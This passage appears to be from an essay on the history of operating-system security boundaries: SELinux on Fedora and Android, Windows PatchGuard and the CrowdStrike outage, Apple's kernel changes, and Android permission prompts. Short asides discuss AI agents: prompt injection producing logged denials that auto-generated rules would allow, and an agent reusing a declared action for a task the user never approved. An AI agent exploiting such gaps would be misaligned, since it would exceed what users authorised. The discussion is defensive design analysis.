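The best figures come from Smolt, a program that collected hardware details from Fedora users who opted in. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux enabled on 46.7 percent of 347,347 computers. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, noted that the total included older systems that had never reported whether SELinux was on. For Fedora 8 alone, the figure was 94 percent. In June 2010, Wade (2010), who worked at Red Hat, reported that 33 percent of users turned it off. A month later one developer wrote that "Nobody I know enables SELinux", and Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied with Smolt's latest figure, 68.9 percent enabled.

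Developers disagreed about which way these figures erred. Poettering (2009), in *What I HATE about F11*, suspected that Smolt collected its data during installation, before people had time to disable anything. Morris replied that the published figure was probably too low because it counted computers that reported nothing about SELinux. The figures may also count computers in log-only mode as "enabled". Most Fedora users in the sample probably left SELinux on, but a large minority didn't, and that minority may have included many of the people who wrote Fedora's software.

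Smolt's volunteers can't be taken to represent the administrators of company servers, for whom there is only anecdotal evidence. For example, *With RHEL 5, Red Hat goes to bat for SELinux* (Webster, 2007) reports one administrator's complaint that "Is SELinux turned on?" had become an administrator's first question when anything went wrong. He kept SELinux off in his own data centre.

People who tried to write rules themselves had a harder time. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, asked 39 people, most of them comfortable with computers, to restrict a web browser and a game with three different tools. SELinux scored 34.6 out of 100 for usability, against 54.9 for AppArmor. Seven participants' SELinux machines froze at start-up, apparently because of the rules they had written. Of the 31 whose results counted, only seven produced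 a browser policy that was in force, and the browser ran under only three of those. The third tool, which scored 70.2, was the researchers' own, so its lead deserves some caution, although bias does not easily explain the frozen machines.

SELinux eventually became normal on servers. SUSE, another Linux company, now ships version 16.0 of its server system with SELinux enforcing by default. But SELinux can still cause problems, even for its own vendor. Horky's *The SELinux problem that cast a months long shadow* describes a February 2024 Red Hat update that crashed the company's monitoring service on every system with SELinux enabled. Red Hat released a fix within two days but couldn't install it on customers' machines, and had to work out which customers to contact.

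### Android starts by allowing almost everything

Android runs on the Linux kernel and already gave each app its own Linux account, so one app couldn't normally read another's files. But several system programs ran as root, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole phone. Smalley and Robert Craig, also of the NSA, adapted SELinux to close this gap and described the result in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013). They wanted a policy that neither users nor app developers would notice. Theirs had 1,251 allow rules, compared with 96,010 in Fedora's, and had almost no effect on speed.

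Google introduced SELinux over several releases.

| Android version | What SELinux did |
|---|---|
| 4.2 and earlier | Nothing; it was disabled |
| 4.3 (2013) | Ran in log-only mode |
| 4.4 (2013) | Restricted four system programs, out of 47 domains |
| 5.0 (2014) | Enforced rules on every domain, though some rules were still very broad |
| 6.0 (2015) | No longer used the "unconfined" domain |

The four programs in Android 4.4 were installd, which sets up apps' data folders; netd, which manages the network; vold, which mounts storage; and zygote, which starts apps. In a preview of version 5.0, the policy confined 49 of 61 domains, including those of all third-party apps, according to *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* (Smalley, 2014).

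Google began with a looser policy than the NSA's. Im, Chen and Wallach (2018), in *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, found an early change in which a Google engineer put every domain into an unconfined group that could do almost anything. The engineer wrote that the rules would be "incrementally tightened to improve security". A policy with fewer rules can still be very loose. In this case, the number of rules fell from about 1,000 to 200, but the number of separate permissions they granted, counting each combination of process label, object label, kind of object and operation, rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000.

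Because the policy in version 4.3 allowed nearly everything, engineers can have learned little from the log-only stage about which strict rules would break phones. They could at least confirm that phones were able to load a policy and label their files. The ability to put a single domain in log-only mode while the rest of the system stayed enforcing, which Smalley explained in another 2014 talk, came later and was more useful. Engineers could write narrow rules for one program, watch the log, correct the rules and then enforce them. They took about a year and a half to eliminate the unconfined group.

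Log-only mode records only what programs do during the trial, so even a long trial may miss something, such as a job that runs once a year. Im and colleagues also describe how developers commonly feed the logged denials into a tool that writes rules to allow them. This clears the log but may also permit actions that should be blocked. Google still introduces rules in stages. According to daily.dev's *Further hardening Android GPUs*, it first made recent restrictions on graphics drivers opt-in to find out what would break, then applied them to all apps by default.

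### What the policy stopped

Smalley and Craig tested their policy against published attacks that they had not read about when they wrote it. One, GingerBreak, exploited a flaw in vold, which ran as root and didn't check who sent it messages. The policy first stopped the attack from gathering information about vold. When the researchers allowed that step to see what would happen next, the policy stopped the attack from opening the channel it needed to send vold a message. When they allowed that too, the policy stopped vold from running the attacker's program. After they had removed every obstacle, the attacker got a command line running as root, but it still had its old SELinux label and none of root's powers.

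There is also evidence from real phones. Smalley reported that SELinux in Android 4.4 had made another flaw in vold unexploitable. The flaw dated from 2010, and Google fixed it only in version 4.4.3. Kralevich (2017), in *Honey I Shrunk The Attack Surface*, listed further flaws that the policy had blocked, including one in a Nexus phone's wireless driver. These individual cases don't show how many attacks SELinux prevented.

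SELinux runs inside the kernel, so it can't reliably protect against flaws in the kernel itself. By 2016 kernel flaws made up a growing share of Android's security bugs. The Google talk *Android: protecting the kernel* attributes this to restrictions elsewhere that had made root access much less useful, and to Google paying researchers more for kernel bugs. The first reason suggests that these restrictions worked well enough to make attackers target the kernel instead.

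The protection reached phones slowly. In February 2015, 41 percent of the devices that contacted Google's services ran Android 4.4 or later, according to Google's *Android Security 2014 Report* (2015). 2016 was the first year in which more than half of Android devices enforced SELinux throughout.

The policy also became hard to maintain. Im and colleagues found that it grew roughly exponentially up to 2018 and had little public documentation. In one case, 23 overlapping rules granted the same permission, so an engineer would have had to change all 23 to withdraw it.

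### Why Android succeeded where Fedora struggled

Most of the difference comes from who controlled what was on the device. Google and the phone makers knew which system programs would run and where they kept their files. Smalley and Craig could forbid vold from running programs outside the system's own storage because no phone needed it to. A Fedora user could install anything and keep web pages in any folder. Android phone owners also had no ordinary setting to turn SELinux off, and since version 4.4 phone makers have had to leave it enforcing to pass Google's compatibility tests. Its near-universal use on newer phones therefore doesn't show that people liked it or even knew about it.

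Starting with system programs helped, but Fedora's targeted policy also started with them, and it lasted too. The attempt to cover everything at once failed in 2004.

The lack of prompts explains less than it seems to, because SELinux didn't ask Fedora's users for permission either. Their software failed, and they had to find out why. Android apps seldom ran into a denial because the new rules mostly reinforced limits that apps already had. The permissions that users did see, such as access to the camera, stayed in a separate system because the SELinux policy loads when the phone starts and can't change each time a user allows something.

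That makes Android's success hard to repeat on an open desktop, where people expect any program to be able to open any of their files. Fedora got SELinux accepted by leaving those programs unconfined, so they kept their ambient authority.

Access rules for AI agents are harder still to write. An engineer can list what a clock program needs because it does the same job every day, but an agent may need the user's tax folder on Monday and have no reason to open it on Tuesday. Rules broad enough for every possible request would come close to Fedora's unconfined domain. A trial in log-only mode wouldn't solve this, since a logged denial could come from a new task or from a prompt injection, and a tool that turned denials into rules would allow both.

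Mandatory access control can still enforce limits that an agent should never cross, whatever its task. Android's policy, for instance, lets only one system program read the store of cryptographic keys, and even root can't override that. But such limits would be of little help with the mail agent in the earlier example, because the kernel can't determine from a file's label which messages the user asked the agent to send.

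## 2005 to 2026: removing third-party code from the kernel

SELinux can enforce its rules only while the kernel is intact. In the early 2000s, it was not safe to assume this of the Windows kernel, because other companies' code ran inside it. Hardware makers ran drivers there so that Windows could use their printers and graphics cards. Antivirus companies did too, and some of their drivers rewrote parts of the kernel while it was running. Microsoft began restricting third-party kernel code in 2005 and still hasn't finished.

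### Why antivirus programs were in the kernel

To stop malware before it does damage, antivirus software must detect when a program is about to start or open a file. If the antivirus runs as an ordinary program, it often detects this too late, and malware with administrator rights can shut it down. A kernel driver starts early, can intercept other programs' requests and is harder to remove.

Older versions of Windows had few official ways to intercept requests from programs, so many antivirus companies patched the kernel. When a program asks Windows to start another program, the request includes a number. The kernel looks up that number in the system call table to find the address of the function that handles the request, then jumps to it. An antivirus driver could replace that address with the address of its own function, which checked the new program and then either returned an error or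 passed the request to the original function.

Rootkits, which are malware that hides itself, used the same technique. A rootkit could replace the function that lists files with one that left out its own. Patches from legitimate products also caused crashes. If two products patched the same entry and the user removed one, the kernel could jump to an address that no longer held code. Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi said in Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard* that every service pack or new version of Windows broke the products that relied on patching.

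### PatchGuard and signed drivers

Microsoft introduced Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, in 2005 with the 64-bit editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. It checks whether anything has altered the kernel's code or certain important tables, including the system call table, and shuts the computer down if something has. Field explained in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that PatchGuard blocks only this method of attack and doesn't stop malware in general.

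PatchGuard isn't a security boundary in the sense used here. A hostile driver runs in the kernel with the same privileges as the code that checks for changes, so it can try to disable the check, and researchers described ways of doing this within a year. O'Reilly's *Kernel Patch Protection*, an extract from *Windows Internals*, says that PatchGuard "attempts to deter" common patching techniques. PatchGuard did strongly deter honest companies, which couldn't sell a product that might shut down customers' computers after the next update.

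Microsoft did not add the protection to 32-bit Windows because too many existing programs and drivers patched its kernel. 32-bit drivers can't run on 64-bit Windows, so companies moving to the new system had to revise their drivers anyway. Fathi called the move "the only opportunity" to clean up the kernel. Protecting only 64-bit Windows disrupted less existing software, but most people still used the 32-bit version and so remained unprotected.

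With Vista, Microsoft also required drivers on 64-bit Windows to be signed. The kernel loaded only drivers whose signatures could be traced to a certificate authority Microsoft recognised. From 2016, new installations of Windows 10 with Secure Boot, a check on the code that starts the computer, required new drivers to carry Microsoft's own signature. Microsoft is now extending signature checks to ordinary programs with Baseline Security Mode.

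Attackers found ways around driver signing. In 2010 a version of the Alureon rootkit altered the code that runs before Windows starts and used it to load an unsigned driver. Other attackers install an old, signed driver with a known flaw and use the flaw to get into the kernel. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of such drivers, but it can add a driver only after someone discovers that the driver is dangerous.

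Neither measure removed other companies' code from the kernel. A security company could still load a signed driver, as long as the driver used documented interfaces and didn't patch the kernel.

### The dispute of 2006

Cherry (2007) noted in *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* that PatchGuard drew few complaints at first because hardly anyone used 64-bit Windows. The argument became public in autumn 2006, shortly before Vista's release. By then Microsoft was selling its own security service, OneCare, and competitors such as Symantec and McAfee objected to a rival deciding what their products could do.

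Symantec lobbied the European Union, and McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006). The companies said PatchGuard prevented them from offering functions including host-based intrusion prevention, which looks for suspicious behaviour instead of known malicious files, and tamper protection, which keeps malware from disabling the security product. Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs* reported that some companies wanted Microsoft to let qualified security vendors keep modifying the kernel.

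Field rejected an exemption for "known good" companies. He wrote that Microsoft had no reliable way to tell their software from malware, and that an attacker could bundle a trusted product with a malicious one to exploit the exemption. An exemption would also make it harder to protect the kernel later with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system.

Some of the complaints were exaggerated. eWEEK criticised McAfee for giving the impression that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista, when it affected only the 64-bit ones. McAfee also complained that scanners could no longer intercept access to files, but Windows already had a supported interface for that, along with others for the registry and, in Vista, network traffic. But IT World Canada reported that the Gartner analysts Neil MacDonald and John Pescatore saw "a legitimate concern" about behaviour monitoring, because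 products that did it needed kernel access and PatchGuard had no effect on Microsoft's own security products.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was more worried about competition in the market than about the kernel. According to The Irish Times' *EU warns Microsoft on Vista security upgrades*, the Commission's spokesman warned that diversity and innovation could suffer if Microsoft shut out competitors by bundling its own security products with Windows. The Commission sent Microsoft 79 questions about Vista that summer and asked for further changes in September.

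Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006) records two concessions on security that the company announced on 13 October. Windows Security Center, which warns users when their firewall or antivirus is off, would not show its warning if another company had committed to giving the same warning in its own product. PatchGuard would remain, but Microsoft would add kernel interfaces so that security companies could do their work without patching the kernel. Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, stressed that the European Commission doesn't approve products in advance.

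Microsoft had promised new interfaces, which didn't exist yet, but some reports described this as a promise to restore the old access. CDRinfo wrote a week later that Microsoft had pledged to let security companies circumvent PatchGuard, and that McAfee was complaining it hadn't happened. *Timing Remains an Issue with Microsofts New Vista APIs* (Hines, 2006) also reported on the delay in the new interfaces.

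Microsoft published a draft of the interfaces in December 2006, based on requests from 26 security companies. It covered the creation of processes and threads, the protection of security software against tampering, controls on memory, and the loading of programs and libraries. Fathi said it would give the companies most of what they wanted. Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Vista Service Pack 1* confirms that the interfaces shipped with that update, which came out in early 2008.

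Security companies therefore waited nearly three years after PatchGuard first appeared, and about a year after Vista went on sale, for a supported way to do some of what they had done by patching. The delay would have been much worse if most of their customers had used 64-bit Windows. The settlement also gave security companies more reason to stay in the kernel, because the new interfaces were for kernel drivers.

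### The 2009 undertaking

Microsoft made a broader promise on 16 December 2009, in a public undertaking on interoperability. Microsoft (2009) said the undertaking applied to Windows, Windows Server, Office, Exchange and SharePoint, and that developers would get technical documentation and legally binding warranties. The clause on security software requires Microsoft to document the Windows interfaces its own security products use and make them available to competitors.

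The undertaking was a commitment by Microsoft, not a ruling. In it, Microsoft said that it was responding to concerns in a pending competition case and was not admitting any abuse. SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* quotes the Commission as saying that the undertaking was informal from its point of view, but that other companies could enforce it privately.

### Apple closes its kernel in stages

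Apple had a similar problem on the Mac, where antivirus programs, firewalls and drivers used kernel extensions. In June 2019 it announced system extensions, which run outside the kernel, as replacements, and then phased out kernel extensions over two releases.

| macOS version | What happened to kernel extensions |
|---|---|
| 10.13 (2017) | Users had to approve extensions from a new developer |
| 10.15 (October 2019) | Apple shipped the replacements; the old extensions still loaded |
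| 10.15.4 (March 2020) | macOS warned users about extensions that relied on interfaces Apple was withdrawing |
| 11 (November 2020) | macOS stopped loading those extensions by default |

With Apple's Endpoint Security framework, an antivirus program runs as a separate process. When someone opens an app, the kernel pauses the launch and sends the antivirus program a message. The program checks the app and replies "allow" or "deny". If it doesn't reply in time, macOS shuts it down and carries on. A bug in the antivirus program can leave the Mac unprotected, but it shouldn't normally crash the kernel.

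Security companies gave up some control in exchange. Plushcap's *macOS vs Windows*, which summarises a post by the security company Elastic, describes Apple's framework as simpler to use than a Windows file-system driver but more limited. To use the framework, a company also needs an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a particular signed app.

Developers had about 17 months between the announcement and macOS 11, and 13 months with the finished replacements. That was enough for most large security companies. The schedule was tighter for Objective Development, which makes the firewall Little Snitch. In 2020 the company said that Apple's network interface couldn't yet support everything its product did, and that it was working with Apple to add what was missing. Little Snitch 4 didn't run on macOS 11, so the company rewrote it as version 5. People who used products that were no longer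 being updated could either keep an old version of macOS or look for another product.

The first release of macOS 11 also exempted more than fifty of Apple's own apps and services from firewalls built on the new interface. Firewalls that used the old kernel extensions had been able to monitor and block traffic from those apps and services. The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware could send data out through one of the exempt apps, which made the exemption a security hole as well as an unfair advantage. Apple removed it in macOS 11.2, in February 2021.

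Moving security products out of the kernel didn't end compatibility problems. In September 2024, macOS 15 disrupted network connections on Macs running products from CrowdStrike, ESET, Microsoft and others, though the computers still started. Apple took more than two weeks to release a fix.

### One file and 8.5 million crashes

Windows computers had fared much worse two months earlier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on company computers. The update crashed 8.5 million PCs (Cimpanu, 2026, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*). Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected PCs belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

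Falcon has a driver in the kernel, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small data files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one kind of file could define 21 values for the driver to compare, but the driver's code supplied only 20. Earlier files did no harm because they accepted anything for the twenty-first value. The file of 19 July required a particular value, so the driver tried to read the missing one, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed. Windows crashed too because the driver was part of the kernel.

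PatchGuard had nothing to detect, because the driver hadn't modified the kernel. Driver signing didn't help either, because the driver was properly signed and the signature covered its code but not the data files it would later read. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributed the crash to an improperly tested update. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once, rather than starting with a small group of machines, which could have exposed the fault.

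CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but recovery took days. When a computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows again, often before the computer could go online and fetch the correction. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts. For many others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. Administrators could not use their usual remote repair tools, which work only when Windows is running. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online.

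### Did Europe keep the kernel open?

After the outage, Microsoft partly blamed its 2009 undertaking. According to Computer Weekly, Microsoft said CrowdStrike had such deep access because it had to give competitors information about Windows "on an equal footing" with its own products. Apple had made no such promise and had closed its kernel.

The undertaking calls for equal treatment but doesn't mention a right to run code in the kernel. Microsoft could have complied by building interfaces outside the kernel, moving its own antivirus program, Defender, onto them, and then closing the kernel to both Defender and its competitors. The Commission said in July 2024 that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised the matter with it.

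Symantec's 2006 dispute with Microsoft was about patching the kernel, and Microsoft never gave in on patching. Stratechery traced the problem back to Symantec's complaint and Microsoft's retreat, but PatchGuard as Microsoft first designed it would have allowed CrowdStrike's driver to load.

Microsoft's explanation still has some merit. Closing the kernel to competitors while Defender stayed inside would have risked a legal challenge, and the Commission had already shown in 2006 that it took such complaints seriously. Microsoft could have closed the kernel despite the undertaking, but at greater expense, because it would have had to rebuild Defender as well. For fifteen years, it doesn't seem to have thought the expense worthwhile.

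### A way out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss alternatives, and in November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make such failures rarer and easier to repair. One part, quick machine recovery, deals with the worst problem of July 2024. If Windows repeatedly fails to start, the computer opens a separate recovery system, connects to the network and looks for a fix from Microsoft. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* noted that administrators would have full control over this feature. Microsoft also began requiring security companies in its partner programme to test updates and release them in stages.

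The Windows endpoint security platform lets security products run outside the kernel. Security companies received a private preview in 2025, and Microsoft released the platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that security products can use it to monitor and block activity involving files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, the part of Windows that keeps track of things programs have open.

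*WESP* (DbgMan, 2026) describes how the platform works, based on reverse engineering. Its core is wesp.sys, a Microsoft driver written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The driver applies rules it receives from security products and contains no list of threats of its own. For example, a security product running outside the kernel can send wesp.sys a rule that blocks programs from starting out of a certain folder. When someone tries to open a program in that folder, wesp.sys finds the matching rule, blocks the launch and can notify the product.

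If the security product crashes, Windows should keep running. But a rule that blocked an essential part of Windows could still stop a computer from starting, even if no driver had crashed. Microsoft says Windows can recover if a product or rule causes trouble during startup, but nobody has yet had to test this on millions of machines.

Adoption has barely begun. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint are due to support the platform by the end of 2026. ESET and CrowdStrike plan to follow in the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by mid-2027. Most of these companies will keep some code in the kernel for now. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, and Cimpanu also describes a partial move. An old driver can still crash a computer that also runs the new interface, so the number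 of products that support the platform will be a poor measure of safety compared with the number that no longer install a driver.

Microsoft has done better than in 2006 in one respect, because the replacement is available while kernel drivers are still allowed. Security companies can try it on real computers, report what is missing and go back to their drivers if it fails. But they have little reason to hurry. Apple set a deadline and most of its developers switched within a year and a half, though it had far fewer business customers with old security software.

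Microsoft's treatment of its own products is harder to judge. In 2006, as Field pointed out, it applied the same rule to everyone, and it told eWEEK that its own OneCare had no more right to patch the kernel than other products. The rule still hurt competitors more, because their products relied on patching and Microsoft's didn't. Defender has since taken a large share of the market. Microsoft responded to rivals' concerns in CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’*, saying that it gives them interfaces, documentation and early access to changes. It also involved them in designing the new platform, which Cimpanu sees as a way to avoid accusations of favouring Defender.

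Even so, competitors that move to the platform will depend on Microsoft more than before. DbgMan found that wesp.sys checks each program's credentials before accepting rules from it, so Microsoft can now recognise trusted security products, which Field had said it couldn't reliably do. Microsoft also decides which events the driver reports. A company that invents a new way to detect attacks may need a new kind of event, and would have to ask Microsoft, its competitor, to add it. Defender won't support the platform until a preview in early 2027, after Bitdefender and Sophos. If Microsoft later bars other companies' security drivers, it will have to remove Defender's at the same time or explain to the Commission why it kept them.

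## 2008 to 2025: permissions on phones

Apple and Google set the first boundaries between apps on their phones when there was little existing software to break. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that October. Developers were writing their apps from scratch, so nobody had to rewrite one to comply with the rule that no app may read another app's private files. Few users missed being able to open any file in any program, because few were used to doing so on a phone.

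Apple and Google put every app in a sandbox. On an iPhone, each app gets its own folder and can't look into other apps' folders. Android separates apps by giving each one its own Linux account, and SELinux later reinforced this separation. A new phone app therefore starts with much less access than a desktop text editor.

A map app may need the user's location and a messaging app may need their contacts, so neither would work well if it could reach only its own folder. Android asked for all permissions before installation, while Apple asked when an app first tried to use the data. Google switched to Apple's method in 2015, when its store already held more than a million apps.

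### A list before installation

An Android app includes a file in which its developer declares the permissions it needs. In Android's early years, the store listed these permissions after the user pressed "Download". The user could accept them all or cancel the installation, and saw no further prompts after accepting. Version 2.2 had 134 permissions, with labels such as "Read phone state and identity".

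*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used this list. In autumn 2011, the researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. These 25 didn't know that the study was about security. The researchers told them to find and install a coupon app and, once they had passed the page with the list, asked them what had been on it.

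Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess, four (17 percent) had looked at the permission list. Ten hadn't looked but knew such lists existed, and the other ten had never noticed them. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent. But 17.5 percent of the survey group said they had looked at permissions before their last download, which makes the low figure of 17 percent easier to believe.

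Even fewer people understood the list. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though, and about half of all answers contained at least one correct option. Some of the confusion came from Android's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. The researchers themselves misjudged the question about the camera permission, because they discovered only later that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission.

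Three of the ten people who knew about the permission lists but hadn't looked said they used to read them. That fits habituation, since about 90 percent of apps showed a warning. But a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a time a permission made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues hoped this minority could protect the others by writing reviews, which nearly everyone in the study read.

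### Apple's prompts, and what they missed

An iPhone prompt covered one kind of data and appeared when an app first requested it. The user could refuse and still keep the app. The timing also gave the user some context, since a person who had just tapped "Find restaurants near me" could guess why the app was requesting their location.

At first Apple used these prompts for little besides location, and any app could read the user's contacts without asking. In February 2012 a developer discovered that the social app Path was uploading people's address books. That September, Apple added prompts for contacts, calendars and photos in iOS 6, and applied them to existing apps as well as new ones.

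If a phone asks the user only once to grant a permission, the app can later use it without the user noticing. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often this happens. They modified Android 4.1 to record every use of a permission and lent phones running it to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75 percent of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60 percent the screen was off.

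Most of those requests were harmless. The most common one checked whether the phone had a network connection, about once every three seconds. But apps also often requested the user's location, and the icon meant to show this appeared for only 0.04 percent of location requests. Android showed the icon only when an app used GPS, but apps usually got the location from phone masts, nearby Wi-Fi networks or an earlier reading.

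The modified phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35 percent, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they would have blocked, they thought the app didn't need the data, as when one participant's alarm clock accessed their location.

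The participants were answering a hypothetical question and lost nothing by refusing. The study still showed why neither existing method was enough. Apps used the twelve sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds, so a prompt each time would have made the phone unusable. If Android asked only the first time, a user might allow location while looking at a map and never learn that the app was still checking it overnight. Something similar could happen with declared actions, which are operations that an app publishes so that an AI agent can use them without the screen. A user might approve one for a particular task and not know that the agent later called it for another.

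### Android 6.0 and the target level

Google released Android 6.0 in October 2015. Apps now had to ask the user, while running, for any of the 24 permissions that Android classed as dangerous, including the camera, location and calendar. Users could withdraw a permission later in the phone's settings. Android still granted low-risk permissions, such as internet access, at installation.

Suppose a bookkeeping app photographs receipts. When the user taps "Add receipt", the app checks whether it has camera permission. If it doesn't, it asks Android to show the prompt, which appears only after the app's current piece of code has finished. Android then passes the user's answer to a different part of the app. If the user agreed, the app opens the camera. If not, a well-written app lets the user type the amount instead.

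Under the old rules, the developer had simply opened the camera. Converting an app to the new rules could be difficult, according to *DPerm* (Bogdănaş, 2017). Developers first had to find every place where their app used protected data, sometimes deep inside other companies' code, and Google's documentation was incomplete. Testing didn't reliably reveal mistakes, because instead of reporting an error when permission was missing, many Android functions returned an empty list, as if the user had no contacts.

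Google had chosen this behaviour to protect old apps. An app written in 2013 had no code to handle a refusal, but it could probably cope with an empty address book. For the same reason, Google didn't make old apps use the new prompts. Each Android app declares a target level, the operating system version whose rules it follows, and Android 6.0 is level 23. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) explains that an app targeting level 22 or lower still received all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. The user could then withdraw them by hand, so Google's *Android 6.0 Testing Guide* told developers to test every app, including those that did not target the new version.

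This kept old software working, but it let developers choose which rules applied to them. A malicious developer could write a new app in 2018, declare level 22 and avoid the prompts. Cunningham (2019), of Google's Android security team, wrote that more than 95 percent of the spyware Google detected outside its own store did this deliberately. *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps* pointed out that the store didn't display an app's target level, so ordinary users couldn't easily notice when an app declared an old one. The paper also described an earlier case, in which Google fixed a serious flaw in Android's built-in browser component only for apps that targeted level 17 or higher. Other apps remained vulnerable years later, even on phones that contained the fix.

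Android did stop apps from moving back to a lower target level. A developer at Mozilla found that once a phone had a version of Firefox targeting level 23, Android would not install a version targeting level 22 over it. People who already had the app kept all the permissions they had accepted under the old rules, so only new users saw the prompts.

### Why developers waited

Phone users could not switch off runtime permissions the way Windows users could switch off User Account Control. Adoption depended on people getting new phones and on developers raising their target API levels. Android 6.0 did not pass 5 percent of devices until April 2016, so few users would have seen the prompts at first.

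Developers were slow to adopt the new rules even as phones that supported them spread. Bogdănaş found that 25 percent of the 1,980 apps in F-Droid, a store for open-source software, had moved to level 23 or higher by November 2016. Most of those apps used no dangerous permissions and so had nothing to convert, which makes the figure weak evidence of how hard conversion was. *Intra-Library Collusion* (2017) covered more popular software, the 15,052 apps with over a million downloads on Google Play. About 60 percent still targeted level 22 or lower. Of those, 64 percent had been updated since Android 6.0 came out, on average almost a year after its release. Nearly four in ten of the popular apps therefore had developers who were still updating them but had kept the old rules.

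*Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) argues that many of these developers were waiting on purpose. The study tracked 13,599 popular apps monthly from April 2016 to March 2018 and recorded when each one moved to the new rules. It counted a permission as essential if more than 75 percent of similar apps also asked for it. For example, most navigation apps need location, but few need the call log. Apps that asked for more non-essential permissions moved later, while the number of essential permissions made no difference to timing.

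Programming effort doesn't easily explain those results, because a prompt for location takes about as much programming as a prompt for the call log. The same apps also hadn't delayed moving to Android 5.0 and 5.1, which didn't restrict their access to data. However, the measure of which permissions are essential is crude, and an unusual app can need permissions that most apps don't. Advertising code from other companies may also explain some of the extra permissions, and a small developer can't rewrite that code. But a developer who depends on those ads still has a reason to delay the move to a version that restricts access to data.

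In the *Management Science* version of their paper, Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) reported that apps that delayed upgrading lost downloads and ratings. NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?* attributes this partly to users noticing that they couldn't refuse individual permissions, and partly to Google's store ranking such apps lower. Many developers evidently accepted the loss or didn't know about the ranking.

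Not all excessive requests were deliberate. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists other causes, including poor documentation, support for old phones, and developers forgetting to remove permissions that Android no longer required. A reminder could fix some of these. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) reported that 59 percent of apps dropped some permissions after Google warned their developers about unusual ones.

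### The store sets a deadline

Google used its store to end most of the delay. In December 2017, Cunningham announced in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* that Google Play would soon reject new apps and updates with old target levels. Developers had eight months' notice for new apps and eleven for updates. The required level would then rise every year. Large companies had fallen behind too. Facebook's app still targeted level 23, by then two years old, according to PhoneArena's *Google to start imposing the latest Android features on app devs*.

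| Date | What Google required |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Apps that target level 23 or higher must ask for dangerous permissions while running |
| August 2018 | New apps on Google Play must target level 26 (Android 8.0) or higher |
| November 2018 | Updates to existing apps must do so too |
| November 2022 | Google Play starts to hide apps that have fallen more than two years behind from new users with newer phones |
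| October 2023 | Android 14 refuses to install apps that target a level below 23 |

According to Cunningham, more than 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018. Large Chinese app stores, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, planned to require API level 26 in 2019. Google also began warning users who installed an outdated app from any other source.

The 2018 rule had one large gap. A developer could keep an app under the old rules indefinitely by not updating it. Google's *Expanding Play's Target Level API Requirements to Strengthen User Security* (2022) extended the requirement to existing apps, although people who had already installed an old app could still reinstall it. Apps from outside the store kept the exemption until Android 14, eight years after the prompts first appeared, and lost it only on phones that received the new version.

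The long exemption let people keep apps whose developers had disappeared, and it prevented any Android release from suddenly breaking many of the store's apps. But Google set no end date in 2015, so developers who profited from the old rules had no reason to hurry. Google could have allowed the same three years and announced the deadline at the start. It could also have denied the exemption to apps new to the store, which had no existing users to protect.

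### How often people refuse

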